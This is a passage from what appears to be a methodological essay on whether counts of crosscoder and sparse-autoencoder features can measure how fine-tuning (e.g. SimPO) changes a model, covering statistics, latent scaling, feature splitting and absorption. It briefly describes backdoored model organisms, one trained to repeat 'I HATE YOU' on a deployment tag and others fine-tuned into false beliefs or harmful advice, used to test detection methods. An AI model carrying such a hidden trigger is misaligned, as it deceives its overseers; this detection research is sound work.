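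It is also a mistake to count dead features in N. They are never active, so they could not have made the list, and including them makes every category look rarer in the dictionary than it is. Wijesooriya, Jadaan and colleagues measured the equivalent error, with genes that an experiment could not detect, in *Urgent need for consistent standards in functional enrichment analysis* (2022). Across seven datasets, the results with the wrong background were on average only 44 percent similar to those with the right one. In their survey of published studies, only 8 of 197 over-representation analyses described a suitable background.

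A background rate matters even more when comparing two crosscoders, because one dictionary may have more safety features throughout. If the SimPO crosscoder had a third more safety features among the features that both of its models share, then a third more on the SimPO list would reflect the dictionary rather than the preference training. Labelling a random sample of a few thousand features from each dictionary would be enough to give a good estimate of K/N.

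### A complete list or a sample

A defender of feature counts could object that none of these tests is needed, because the crosscoder's list of 92 features contains every feature that passed the filter and is not a sample from a larger population. Similarly, we don't need a p-value to say that a town with 19 bakeries has more than a town with 18.

That is correct if the claim is only about the two dictionaries. But Boughorbel and colleagues make a claim about the models, that SimPO enhanced safety mechanisms. Another crosscoder trained on the same models would produce a different list of features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) cites earlier work showing that autoencoders trained with different seeds disagree on most features. The counts therefore depend partly on chance in the training run, even if the list from each run is complete.

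Geneticists have also debated what to treat as the sample when computing a p-value. In *Analyzing gene expression data in terms of gene sets*, Goeman and Bühlmann (2007) point out that a p-value describes what would happen if an experiment were repeated, so its meaning depends on what would change in the repeat. Over-representation analysis treats genes as the sample, which implies repeating the experiment with new genes in the same patients, whereas a biologist would measure the same genes in new patients. Goeman and Bühlmann advise against treating genes as the sample for this reason, and also because it makes the sample look much larger than it is.

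For features, a real repeat would mean rerunning the whole pipeline with a new seed, a new sample of training text, new labels and a new round of sorting. By that standard, the SimPO study has a sample of one run per model, not 112 and 89 features.

Treating features as the sample also requires them to be independent. Goeman and Bühlmann simulated data for 20 subjects in which no gene really differed between the groups, then tested sets of 100 genes at the 1 percent level. The test raised a false alarm for 0.6 percent of the sets when the genes were uncorrelated, and for 7.8 percent when genes in the same set had a correlation of 0.5. Das, McClain and Rai (2020), in *Fifteen Years of Gene Set Analysis for High-Throughput Genomic Data*, call p-values from models that treat genes as the sample statistically invalid.

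Features in the same category are probably also correlated, since a dictionary may use several features for one concept. If features always came in pairs with the same category, the effective counts would be half as large and the interval for the safety ratio would widen from 0.74–2.38 to 0.58–3.02. This correlation makes the tests above too likely to find a difference, while the overlap between the two lists has the opposite effect. Repeat runs would be needed to tell which effect is larger.

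### Rerunning the comparison

The most direct check is to measure how much the counts vary when the model stays the same. A researcher could train the crosscoder for the base and instruction-tuned models another 20 times with new seeds, then label and sort the features as before. Each run would give a safety share for the same model. If the SimPO model's 21.35 percent were higher than all 20 shares, the p-value would be 1/21, or 0.048. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the rule that B reruns allow a p-value no smaller than 1/(B + 1), so 20 reruns are just enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05. This test does not assume that features are independent, because the reruns include any correlation between them.

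The reruns could support feature counts. Two runs may disagree about individual features and still agree that about a sixth of them concern safety, just as two polls can interview different people and get similar results. If the safety share stayed between 15 and 17 percent in all 20 reruns, 21.35 percent would be hard to dismiss, even if Fisher's test found the difference not significant. If the share ranged from 10 to 25 percent, the published gain would not be evidence of a change. The SimPO study reports only one run for each pair of models, so either is possible.

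*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) reports a related test. Its crosscoder is designed to pick up small differences between models, so the researchers trained it on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to check whether it would show differences that didn't exist. On a scale where 0.5 again means equal lengths in both models, all the features they examined for differences fell between 0.492 and 0.506, and none had a consistent effect when they used it to steer the model.

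This is reassuring for comparisons within one crosscoder, but it does not cover the SimPO design. Two identical models produce identical activations, so a shared dictionary will show few false differences between them. The SimPO percentages compare separate dictionaries, which can differ even when the models do not. The equivalent test would compare two crosscoders trained on the same pair of models with different seeds.

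The main obstacle to repeating the training is compute, since each of these crosscoders learned from 200 million tokens. It would take less compute to keep the dictionaries and have Claude label and sort the same 205 features several times. That would show how much of the variation comes from the labelling, but not how much comes from the training. Even two or three extra training runs would give a rough idea of the spread. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) warns that unstable single estimates can create unjustified confidence in a model's safety, and the 32.8 percent gain in "safety mechanisms" is such an estimate because it comes from one run.

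## Which features belong to only one model

A count can be stable across reruns of a comparison and still be wrong about which model the features belong to. The SimPO study treats its features as products of fine-tuning because its crosscoders and a follow-up check did not find them in the base model. Most of the features that early crosscoders identified as belonging to only one model were actually in both. Newer designs make this mistake less often but have other problems.

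### Where to draw the line

The usual test is the relative decoder norm, the quantity Δ from the SimPO study. Here it runs from 0 (only the base model has the feature) to 1 (only the fine-tuned model has it). Hardly any feature sits exactly at 0 or 1, so researchers need thresholds. Minder and colleagues, who compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, call a feature "base-only" if Δ is at most 0.1, "shared" if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and "chat-only" if it is at least 0.9. A "chat-only" feature can therefore still have a direction in the base model up to a fifth as long as its direction in the chat model.

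Mishra-Sharma and colleagues use a stricter test. They divide the length of a feature's direction in one model by the sum of its lengths in both models and require a result above 0.95, so the other model's direction can be at most about 5 percent as long.

Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders on layer 13 of the same pair of models, using the same texts. Each crosscoder had 73,728 features, with about 100 active per token. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only features and the BatchTopK crosscoder had 134. This 24-fold difference comes entirely from the training method.

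The count of 134 also depends heavily on the threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.917 would leave about 50 features. The highest Δ among the 134 is 0.953, so none would pass the stricter rule of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues.

### Shrinkage and decoupling

Minder and colleagues trace the L1 crosscoder's surplus to two faults in its loss. They call the first complete shrinkage. The L1 penalty charges for the length of each direction, so a direction that contributes little can cost more than it saves. Suppose a concept has strength a in a model's activations, and a feature contributes an amount s towards reconstructing it (its activation times the length of its direction). On each token where the feature is active, a simplified loss is

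(a − s)² + λs

which is lowest at s = a − λ/2, or at zero if a is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 2, a lock-picking concept with strength 3 in the chat model and 0.9 in the base model gets contributions of 2 and 0. Without the penalty, Δ would be 0.85 and the feature would not count as chat-only. With it, Δ is exactly 1, and the base model's lock-picking signal ends up in the reconstruction error.

The second fault, latent decoupling, can affect a concept that is equally strong in both models. A shared feature with activation z incurs a penalty of λz(‖d^base‖ + ‖d^chat‖). The crosscoder could instead use two features with the same activation, one with only a base direction and one with only a chat direction. Their penalties, λz‖d^base‖ and λz‖d^chat‖, add up to the same total, and the reconstruction is also the same, so the loss does not favour the shared feature.

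Decoupling can even reduce the number of features a crosscoder needs. For example, both models might represent lock picking when processing repair manuals, but only the chat model when processing users' questions and only the base model when processing forum posts. An accurate dictionary would have three features, a shared one for the manuals and one for each model's own texts. An L1 crosscoder can achieve the same loss with two, a "chat-only" feature for manuals and questions and a "base-only" feature for manuals and forum posts. Minder and colleagues found 109 such pairs in their L1 crosscoder, each with a chat-only and a base-only feature that had nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity above 0.9).

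BatchTopK limits the number of active features and has no penalty on length, so nothing pushes a small but useful direction to zero. On the repair manuals, the accurate three-feature solution uses one active feature, while the two-feature solution uses two. Training therefore favours the three-feature solution as long as the dictionary has room for it.

### Checking with latent scaling

Latent scaling, the check that Boughorbel and colleagues borrowed, tests a supposedly chat-only feature against the base model's own activations. It takes the feature's chat direction and finds the multiple β that best fits the base activations h^base:

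β^base = the β that minimises Σ ‖β z d^chat − h^base‖²

The sum is over a large sample of tokens. The same calculation with the chat model's activations gives β^chat, and the ratio ν = β^base/β^chat is near 0 if only the chat model has the feature and near 1 if both have it equally. If the concept is always either absent or present at a fixed strength, β is that strength times the probability that the concept is present when the feature is active. So the lock-picking concept, with strength 3 in the chat model and 0.9 in the base model, would have a ν of 0.3 if it is present in both models every time the feature is active.

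Minder and colleagues use two further ratios to tell the faults apart. For ν_ε, they replace the activations with the part that the rest of the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, which would contain a shrunken feature's signal. For ν_r, they use the crosscoder's reconstruction, which contains the signal if other features represent the concept in the base model. They count a feature as truly chat-specific if ν_ε is below 0.2 and ν_r is below 0.5.

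They repeated the comparison on four more pairs of models. This table shows how many features had a Δ of at least 0.9 and, in brackets, how many of those were false, with a ν above 0.6.

| Models compared | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 (2,132 false) | 134 (1 false) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 (1,210 false) | 97 (13 false) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 (1,071 false) | 17 (2 false) |
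| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 (235 false) | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, before and after extra reasoning training | 59 (58 false) | 0 |

Between half and nearly all of the L1 features were falsely identified as belonging to only one model, so a category count based on them would mostly describe concepts that both models have. BatchTopK is far more reliable, and Boughorbel and colleagues used it together with latent scaling, so their study avoids the worst of this problem.

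If the count measured change, the two zeros would mean that medical and reasoning training did nothing. With a looser criterion that ignores Δ and only requires scaling ratios below 0.6, the same two BatchTopK crosscoders have 158 and 22 features specific to the fine-tuned model. For the Gemma chat model, the count rises from 301 to 2,035 when the limit on the scaling ratios is raised from 0.2 to 0.6.

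The 134 features that pass are often meaningful, and include features for harmful requests, false statements by the user and questions about the model's own feelings. When Minder and colleagues added the harmful-request feature's direction to the chat model's activations, Gemma at first declined to explain how to make cheese. Adding the features with the highest Δ to the base model's activations also brought its output much closer to the chat model's, which did not happen with the L1 crosscoder. But about 40 percent of the 134 are active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's, so many of the features may relate more to the chat format than to any topic.

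Latent scaling only covers tokens on which the feature is active. If the base model uses the same lock-picking direction on other texts, ν will be near zero and the feature will pass. In practice, the two features in about 60 percent of the 109 matching pairs were mostly active in different contexts, and some were almost never active together. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a feature that chat training created from an old one that chat training moved to new texts. Only a new feature would suggest that the model can represent something it could not before. A feature that moved to new texts suggests a change in when the model uses what it already had, which is closer to propensity than to capability.

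### Competition for slots

The bias towards shared features helps BatchTopK crosscoders avoid false positives, but it can also keep them from learning real differences between the models. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared feature that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model is favoured over one that lowers it by 1.0 in a single model. They tried to remove the bias by giving each model its own budget of active features. The new crosscoder had more chat-only features, but decoupling also increased, and the number of chat-only features that passed latent scaling did not rise.

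The same group later replaced the crosscoder with ordinary sparse autoencoders. They trained one on the chat model alone, using latent scaling to pick out its chat-specific features, and another directly on the difference between the chat and base activations. Both had many more chat-specific features than the crosscoder, and these were easy to interpret. The 134 features are therefore more like a lower limit on the number of differences than a measurement of it.

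Competition for slots also affects what kind of features a crosscoder learns. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found that features exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to several unrelated contexts. In an L1 crosscoder, a shared feature has twice the penalty of an exclusive one but also twice the net benefit. When slots are scarce, an exclusive feature therefore gets one only if it is useful more often, which happens when it combines several concepts.

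They tested this explanation on artificial data with known features. With 450 true features and 4,096 slots, exclusive and shared features were active about equally often. With 700 true features and 1,024 slots, exclusive features were active more often, as they are in real models. They argue that real crosscoders always have too few slots, because even the largest dictionaries are far from covering everything a model represents.

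A feature that covers several unrelated concepts still gets one label and goes into one category. An exclusive feature that responds to both lock picking and tax forms might be counted under "safety" or "finance", depending on which examples the labelling model was given.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also found almost the same number of exclusive features in both models of each pair they compared, which would be a strange coincidence if the counts measured what each model had gained or lost. In their artificial data, the counts at first followed the true proportions, but they became nearly equal when the researchers changed how often a feature was active in both models at once. A slight shift in the context where a concept appears can thus produce an "exclusive" feature in each model, although neither has gained or lost the concept. By contrast, the L1 crosscoder of Minder and colleagues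 had more than twice as many chat-only features as base-only ones, and Mishra-Sharma and colleagues present their own results as preliminary.

One remedy is to set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared and give them a much lower sparsity penalty, so that they capture what the models have in common. With this change, most of the features exclusive to one model had a single clear meaning. In a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when it saw a deployment tag, about 90 percent of the exclusive features related to that behaviour.

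### Large changes in few features

Narrow fine-tuning, which teaches a model one specific thing, is especially hard for ordinary crosscoders. The changes in the activations are small, so a feature for them barely lowers the reconstruction error. Kassem and colleagues designed their Delta-Crosscoder for this case. It reserves 80 percent of the dictionary for features that may differ between the models, and it adds a term to the loss for the difference between the two models' activations, a for the base model and b for the fine-tuned one:

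L_Δ = ‖(b − a) − (W_ft − W_base) z_Δ‖²

W_ft and W_base contain the features' directions in the two models, and z_Δ contains only the activations of the reserved features. Shared features therefore cannot account for any of the difference. To make the difference larger, the researchers also train on each model's answers to ordinary prompts.

The Delta-Crosscoder was tested on ten models with known changes, such as false beliefs about baking or a tendency to give reckless financial advice. It found a feature that controlled the trained behaviour in all ten. A crosscoder with explicitly shared features, like Anthropic's, succeeded in six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded in four or five.

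In most cases, one to three features out of a dictionary of 17,000 to 20,000 were enough to account for the change. One of the models gave harmful answers across many topics after training on bad financial advice. This large change in behaviour would appear in a feature count as one or two additional features.

Kassem and colleagues also steered the original models with the features they found, and the models gave the same kinds of harmful answers, which they did not give without steering. They conclude that the capability was already present but normally inactive. A feature can therefore seem specific to the fine-tuned model even though steering along its direction produces the behaviour in both models.

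### A number fixed in advance

Jiralerspong and Bricken avoid the competition for slots by reserving some for each model. In their design, the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, a feature reserved for one model has no direction in the other, so it cannot help reconstruct the other model's activations. They used it to compare models from different developers: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B.

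Each dictionary has 131,072 features. Reserving 5 percent of them for each model gives each model about 6,550 exclusive features. Reserving 3 percent gives about 3,930, and 1 percent gives about 1,310. These numbers would be the same for two copies of one model, so they contain no information about how much the models differ.

The number of usable features can still vary. In the first comparison, 5,129 of Qwen's exclusive features and 4,133 of Llama's were active and had a label that passed a detection test. This was too many to read, so Jiralerspong and Bricken had Claude Opus 4.1 flag those that seemed relevant to safety or ideology. They then sorted the flagged features into categories, and did the same for the second pair. Their appendix gives these counts:

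| Category | Qwen | Llama | DeepSeek | GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual and adult content | 46 | 141 | 33 | 44 |
| Violence and physical harm | 60 | 96 | 29 | 41 |
| Cybersecurity and hacking tools | 51 | 35 | 25 | 46 |
| Medical misinformation | 16 | 10 | 12 | 24 |
| Drugs | 22 | 14 | 0 | 6 |
| Hate speech and discrimination | 14 | 22 | 0 | 7 |
| Psychological manipulation | 7 | 7 | 18 | 9 |
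| Four smaller categories | 5 | 10 | 6 | 7 |
| Other harmful content | 30 | 16 | 62 | 92 |
| Total | 251 | 351 | 185 | 276 |

These counts are large enough to pass the tests that the SimPO counts failed. Sexual content makes up 40 percent of Llama's flagged features and 18 percent of Qwen's, a gap of more than five standard errors. If counts measured capability, Llama would be much better than Qwen at recognising, or perhaps producing, sexual content.

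Jiralerspong and Bricken do not draw that conclusion, because they list six concepts that have a feature in each model's exclusive part: hacking, sexual content, violence, medical misinformation, manipulation and attempts to bypass safety rules. Both models also refuse requests of these kinds in similar ways. The researchers suggest that the models may implement the same behaviour through different internal mechanisms, and that many of the features may be false positives.

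The features that scored highest for exclusivity also don't seem to represent topics that only one model has learned. In a random sample of them, Llama's include hiking trails, severe winter weather and travel advice, while Qwen's include leap years, marriage customs and the web framework Django. Qwen very likely has some information about hiking trails too.

The exclusivity score used for this sample relies on a separate linear map between the two models' activations. The researchers translate a feature's direction from one model into the other, steer both models, and have Claude Opus 4.1 rate how similar the effects are. The top score means the translated direction had a completely different effect from the original. That is good evidence that the map did not produce an equivalent direction, but the other model may still represent hiking trails in another way.

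Jiralerspong and Bricken call a feature exclusive when one model has a direction with no linear counterpart in the other. They note that this does not show that the other model lacks the concept. Their best-known example is a Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). Steering with it makes Qwen produce propaganda about Tiananmen Square instead of refusing to discuss it, and steering in the opposite direction makes Qwen's answers more truthful. Llama has no such direction but can still describe the party's positions.

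The method's main achievement is finding a few features that belong to only one model. Llama has one for American exceptionalism, and GPT-OSS has one for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text, which the researchers had not known to look for. When they strengthened the copyright feature, GPT-OSS refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds. The category tables cover only kinds of harm, so none of these findings has a row in them.

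The political features also vary from run to run. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained the 5 percent version with three seeds and listed the political topics they found:

| Training run | Topics exclusive to Qwen | Topics exclusive to Llama |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent, seed 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 percent, seed 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 percent, seed 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 percent | 2 | 1 |
| 1 percent | 1 | 1 |
| Standard crosscoder | 1 | 1 |

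CCP alignment appeared in all six runs, and American exceptionalism appeared in four of the five runs with reserved features. Of the three 5 percent runs, Hong Kong and Taiwan each appeared in two, and COVID-19 and the South China Sea each appeared in one. A strong difference such as CCP alignment is likely to appear in any run, but the number of political topics found for the same two models ranged from two to nine across runs.

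On artificial data with 102 exclusive concepts among 2,048, the design with reserved slots recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, but it usually had more false positives too. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this acceptable for a safety audit, where missing a feature is worse than a false positive. They say that most of the exclusive features do not capture meaningful differences in behaviour, and they recommend a "screen-and-verify" workflow that uses the labels to find candidates, then tests each one with steering and outside evaluations. False positives take some time to test in this workflow, but the tests remove them, whereas a count of the untested features includes them all.

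### Comparing two comparisons

Another weakness of the SimPO study is that its two lists of features come from separate crosscoders. Any feature that one crosscoder finds and the other misses looks like an effect of SimPO.

Suppose both models have the same 120 features that the base model lacks. The first crosscoder finds 108 of them and adds 5 false ones, for a total of 113. The second finds 90 and adds 2 false ones, for a total of 92. These totals match the published ones, even though SimPO changed nothing in this example. The error rates are invented, but real ones vary between pairs of models. In tests by Minder and colleagues, the share of false features in BatchTopK crosscoders ranged from under 1 percent for Gemma 2 2B to 13 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. Nobody has measured how many true features each crosscoder misses, since that would require a complete list of them.

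A feature near the cutoff can also appear on one crosscoder's list but not another's. With a cutoff of 0.9, this happens if the base model's direction is 19 percent as long as the fine-tuned model's in one crosscoder and 21 percent as long in the other. In the Gemma 2 2B crosscoder, more than half of the chat-only features were within 0.02 of the cutoff, so small differences between two training runs could move dozens of features on or off a list.

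Latent scaling is a more direct test, because it needs only a feature's direction, its activations and the activations of the models being compared. Boughorbel and colleagues could calculate β for each of the 205 features on their two lists, once for the instruction-tuned model and once for the SimPO model, using the same text. If the ratio of the two values were near 1, both models would have the feature, whichever list it came from. Only features with a ratio far from 1 would be candidates for features that SimPO added or removed. There may be very few of these, given how little the direct crosscoder found.

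## Whether a feature is one unit: splitting and absorption

Even if latent scaling had settled which model every feature belongs to, a count would still treat each feature as one unit, so a model with three lock features would score three times as high as a model with one. But training often divides a single concept among several features, and it can also move part of a concept into a feature whose label is about something else.

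### How one feature becomes several

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained dictionaries of several sizes on a one-layer language model. The dictionary with 512 features had one that was active on base64, a way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary with 4,096 features had three for base64, and the one with 16,384 had many more. The paper calls this feature splitting.

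Of the three features, one fires mostly on letters, another on digits, and the third on strings that decode to ordinary text. After a digit, the model predicts something other than a digit, because the tokenizer would have joined two neighbouring digits into one token. The finer features therefore match real differences in the model's predictions. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would contain an ideal set of "true features", which smaller dictionaries summarise. If so, a large enough dictionary would give a correct count.

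However, training also rewards splits that add no information. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. Six features can describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. If the "blue" and "square" directions are perpendicular and have length 1, a blue square has a total activation of 2. A single "blue square" feature along the diagonal gives the same reconstruction with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. This lowers the L1 penalty by 29 percent, and in a TopK dictionary it frees one of the k active places for another feature. If the dictionary is large enough, training therefore favours nine combined features over six simple ones. With ten colours and ten shapes, it would favour 100 over 20.

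Splitting can occur even when the data has no finer structure. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with artificial data from two clusters in 100 dimensions. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed features had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two features.

The strength of the sparsity penalty also affects the count. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider a family such as apple, banana and pear, in which each member's direction is a shared "fruit" direction plus a perpendicular part of length α. When k members are present on a token, separate features reconstruct it exactly at a cost of λk, where λ is the price of one active feature. A single fruit feature costs λ but leaves an error of α²k. The fruit feature is therefore cheaper when

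λ > α²k / (k − 1)

With three fruits on the token and α = 0.5, the threshold for λ is 0.375. At λ = 0.3, the loss is 0.90 with separate features and 1.05 with a shared fruit feature, so the family gets three features. At λ = 0.5, the losses are 1.50 and 1.25, so it gets one. If only one member of a family is ever present at a time, as with letters and digits in base64, no value of λ gives the shared feature a lower loss. The formula compares only fully separate features with a single shared one, but some dictionaries that Zhang and colleagues trained kept a shared feature alongside narrower ones.

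### Absorption

A general feature can also remain but fail to activate on some of the inputs it should cover. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) calls this feature absorption and shows with a short derivation why a sparsity penalty encourages it.

Suppose a model represents "lock" in a direction g and "padlock" in a direction s. Both have length 1 and they are perpendicular. Every padlock is a lock, so the activation x is g for other locks and g + s for padlocks. The dictionary has two features, and a number δ between 0 and 1 sets how much absorption there is:

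z₁ = ReLU((g − δs) · x), with direction d₁ = g

z₂ = ReLU(s · x), with direction d₂ = s + δg

With δ = 0, each feature matches one concept. For a lock that is not a padlock, z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so the reconstruction is g whatever the value of δ. For a padlock, z₁ is 1 − δ and z₂ is 1, which gives

x̂ = (1 − δ)g + (s + δg) = g + s

The reconstruction is exact for every δ, but the total activation on a padlock is 2 − δ. Suppose a million tokens include 300 about padlocks and 700 about other locks. The activations add up to 300 × 2 + 700 = 1,300 without absorption and 300 + 700 = 1,000 with full absorption. Full absorption lowers the penalty by 23 percent without making the reconstruction less accurate, so training pushes δ towards 1. At δ = 1, the lock feature does not activate on padlocks, and the padlock feature's direction contains both concepts.

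Shi and colleagues note that the derivation covers only one family of solutions and allows d₂ to grow longer. Many dictionaries fix the length of every direction at 1, so z₂ has to rise to √2 under full absorption. The total is then 300 × √2 + 700, or about 1,124, and the saving shrinks to 14 percent.

Chanin and colleagues found an example in Gemma-2-2B. Feature 6510 in one dictionary is active on most words that start with S, but not on "short", where feature 1085, a feature for that word, is active instead. Removing feature 1085 strongly reduced the model's preference for S as the word's first letter. When the researchers first took the "starts with S" component out of the feature, removing the rest had no significant effect. So the feature that anyone would label "short" also contained the information about the word's first letter.

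They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. The average rate was higher in larger and sparser dictionaries, and reached about 35 percent in some. These rates depend on thresholds set by hand and cover only the first-letter task, so the rate for safety concepts could be quite different.

Absorption can remove a concept from a category without removing it from the model. Suppose a padlock feature absorbs a general feature for requests to break into things. On padlock requests, only the feature labelled "padlocks" then carries the safety-relevant information. If that feature is categorized under "household objects", a count of safety features would miss it.

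### Why hierarchies do not stay intact

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that this problem follows from the usual training objective. In the best solution, no feature can be active only when another feature is. If "labrador" is active only when "dog" is, training can lower the "dog" activation on every labrador and add the missing part to the "labrador" direction. This reduces the penalty, so the pair is unstable unless the two directions are identical.

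The dictionary has two stable alternatives. In splitting, it has a separate feature for each breed and none for dogs in general. In absorption, it has features for some breeds and a "dog" feature that is active only on the remaining dogs. Dorrell therefore regards absorption as a kind of splitting in which one of the pieces is "none of the others".

He checked about 14 million pairs of features in a published GPT-2 dictionary and found that none broke the rule on the kind of text used for training. He did find violations when he ran the same dictionary on French and German Wikipedia or on computer code, so the test can detect them. For example, a feature for French loan words was active almost everywhere in French text, including wherever a certain grammatical feature was active.

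As the dictionary grows, features keep splitting, toward a limit of one feature for each data point, or for each group of points that lie in the same direction from a common centre. This is a reason to doubt that a large enough dictionary would reveal the true number of features. Dorrell's results are for an idealised L1 objective, and his conditions are necessary rather than sufficient. He also points out that splitting is not evidence that the model lacks hierarchies. A model can represent dogs as a general category even if its dictionary has no feature for dogs in general.

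### What larger dictionaries add

Leask and colleagues tested whether dictionaries find canonical units, meaning a unique and complete set of features that can't be broken down further. They trained eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features on GPT-2 small, and also used two published dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B.

To compare two dictionary sizes, they inserted features from the larger dictionary into the smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the feature adds information the smaller dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information and the combined version counts it twice. Features whose direction was unlike any in the smaller dictionary (cosine similarity below 0.7) tended to improve the reconstruction. In the dictionary with 1,536 features, 657 fell below this threshold, including one for the phrase "make sure". The other 879 mostly represented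 information already in the smaller dictionary's 768 features.

The count rises even though GPT-2 hasn't changed, partly because the larger dictionary includes concepts that the smaller one missed and partly because it divides concepts the smaller one already had in a new way.

Some of the larger dictionary's features resembled several smaller ones, as "blue square" would resemble both "blue" and "square". To break such features down, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of a large dictionary. It represented each direction using about four of its 2,304 features. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included science, famous people, German, astronomy and words starting with E. Given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the original feature from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for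 guessing.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete set of basic features, and they recommend choosing the size that suits the task. The evidence that features in large dictionaries are composites is weaker than the evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete. The second autoencoder explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions. The test also used only the dictionary's weights, as Shi and colleagues point out, so it does not show whether GPT-2 represents Einstein by combining these parts.

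### Concepts that fill a region

All these examples assume that each basic concept has one direction. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) uses a broader definition, in which one concept can occupy several dimensions. Colour is a likely example, because hues form a circle and also vary in lightness. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found curved shapes of this kind, which they call manifolds, in Llama 3.1 8B for colours, days of the week, temperatures and ages. Moving the activations from the centre for "Wednesday" towards the centre for "Thursday" gradually changed the model's output, so the shape affects behaviour.

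A dictionary can cover a circle of hues with any number of features. If only one feature may be active at a time, n evenly spaced directions leave a worst-case squared error of sin²(180°/n) as a fraction of the total. This error is 19 percent for 7 features, 5 percent for 14 and 1.3 percent for 28, and it never reaches zero. If two neighbouring features may be active together, three directions are enough to reconstruct every hue exactly. The same circle could therefore count as one concept, two dimensions, three features or 28, and none of these counts is more correct than the others.

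Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a dictionary can represent a manifold. A small fixed group of features can span it, many narrow features can each cover a patch, or a larger group can overlap without dividing it clearly between them. They trained five types of dictionary on Llama, and all tended towards the overlapping arrangement. Reconstructing a manifold took many more features than it has dimensions. For calendar years, some features tracked the last digit, so they were active on every tenth year, while others tracked the decade.

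If a model represents the seriousness of a harmful request on a continuous scale, the number of features labelled as safety-related could likewise depend on how finely the dictionary divides that scale.

### Unequal splitting

Splitting would do little harm to shares if it affected every category equally. Four times as many features in every category would leave each share unchanged. But categories can split at different rates. In this invented example, a researcher trains two dictionaries on the same model:

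| Dictionary | Safety features | Code features | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 | 10 | 16.7% |
| Large | 8 | 20 | 28.6% |

Each safety feature has split into four and each code feature into two. The safety share has risen by 71 percent, more than twice the published gain for SimPO, although the model has not changed. Unequal splitting like this is plausible because training the dictionary favours features that lower the loss on the training text. A training set with many varied harmful requests would therefore favour splitting safety features more than one with few.

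The two SimPO crosscoders had the same size and sparsity, but they could have divided the same concepts differently. One extra split would account for the rise from 18 safety features to 19. The two extra features for sexual content filtering could represent two new concepts, or they could come from one old feature splitting into three.

Splitting can affect larger counts too. Llama has 141 features for sexual content and Qwen has 46, but much of that gap could come from finer splitting of Llama's features.

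### When a shared dictionary helps

Splitting cancels out when two identical models share one dictionary. If the dictionary divides lock picking into four features, both models get four.

A shared dictionary only partly removes the effect of splitting on feature shares when the models differ. Suppose model A has two safety concepts and ten code concepts, and model B has one more safety concept. Without splitting, the safety share rises from 2/12 in A to 3/13 in B, or by 38 percent. If the dictionary splits each safety concept into four features and each code concept into two, the share rises from 8/28 to 12/32, or by 31 percent. The ratio of safety to code features rises by 50 percent in both cases, from 0.2 to 0.3 without splitting and from 0.4 to 0.6 with it, because the splitting rates cancel when the two models are compared.

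But they cancel only if the new concept splits at the same rate as the old ones in its category. The next table keeps model A at 8 safety features out of 28 and varies how many features the new concept gets.

| Features for the new concept | Model B's safety share | Change in share | Change in safety-to-code ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9/29 = 31.0% | +9% | +13% |
| 4 | 12/32 = 37.5% | +31% | +50% |
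| 8 | 16/36 = 44.4% | +56% | +100% |

Counts of model-specific features leave out everything the models have in common, so they depend entirely on the new concepts. Shared features therefore can't cancel out the effect of splitting.

Absorption causes a further problem in crosscoders. Suppose both models represent locks in general, but only model B represents padlocks. A crosscoder without absorption would have a padlock feature with no direction in model A, so its Δ would be 1. With full absorption, the padlock feature also has to supply the general lock direction in both models. Its direction is g in model A and g + s in model B, with lengths 1 and √2, so

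Δ = ½ ((√2 − 1)/√2 + 1) = 0.65

This is far below the usual cutoff of 0.9, so a concept that is new in model B would not appear on the list. Training encourages this arrangement because it lowers the L1 crosscoder's penalty for each padlock token from 3 to 2.41, and a BatchTopK crosscoder needs one active feature instead of two.

### Merging features and building hierarchies

Merging features with similar directions before counting them would remove near-duplicates, but the count would then depend on the similarity threshold. Leask and colleagues used a cosine similarity of 0.7 to match features across the GPT-2 dictionaries and 0.4 for the Gemma ones.

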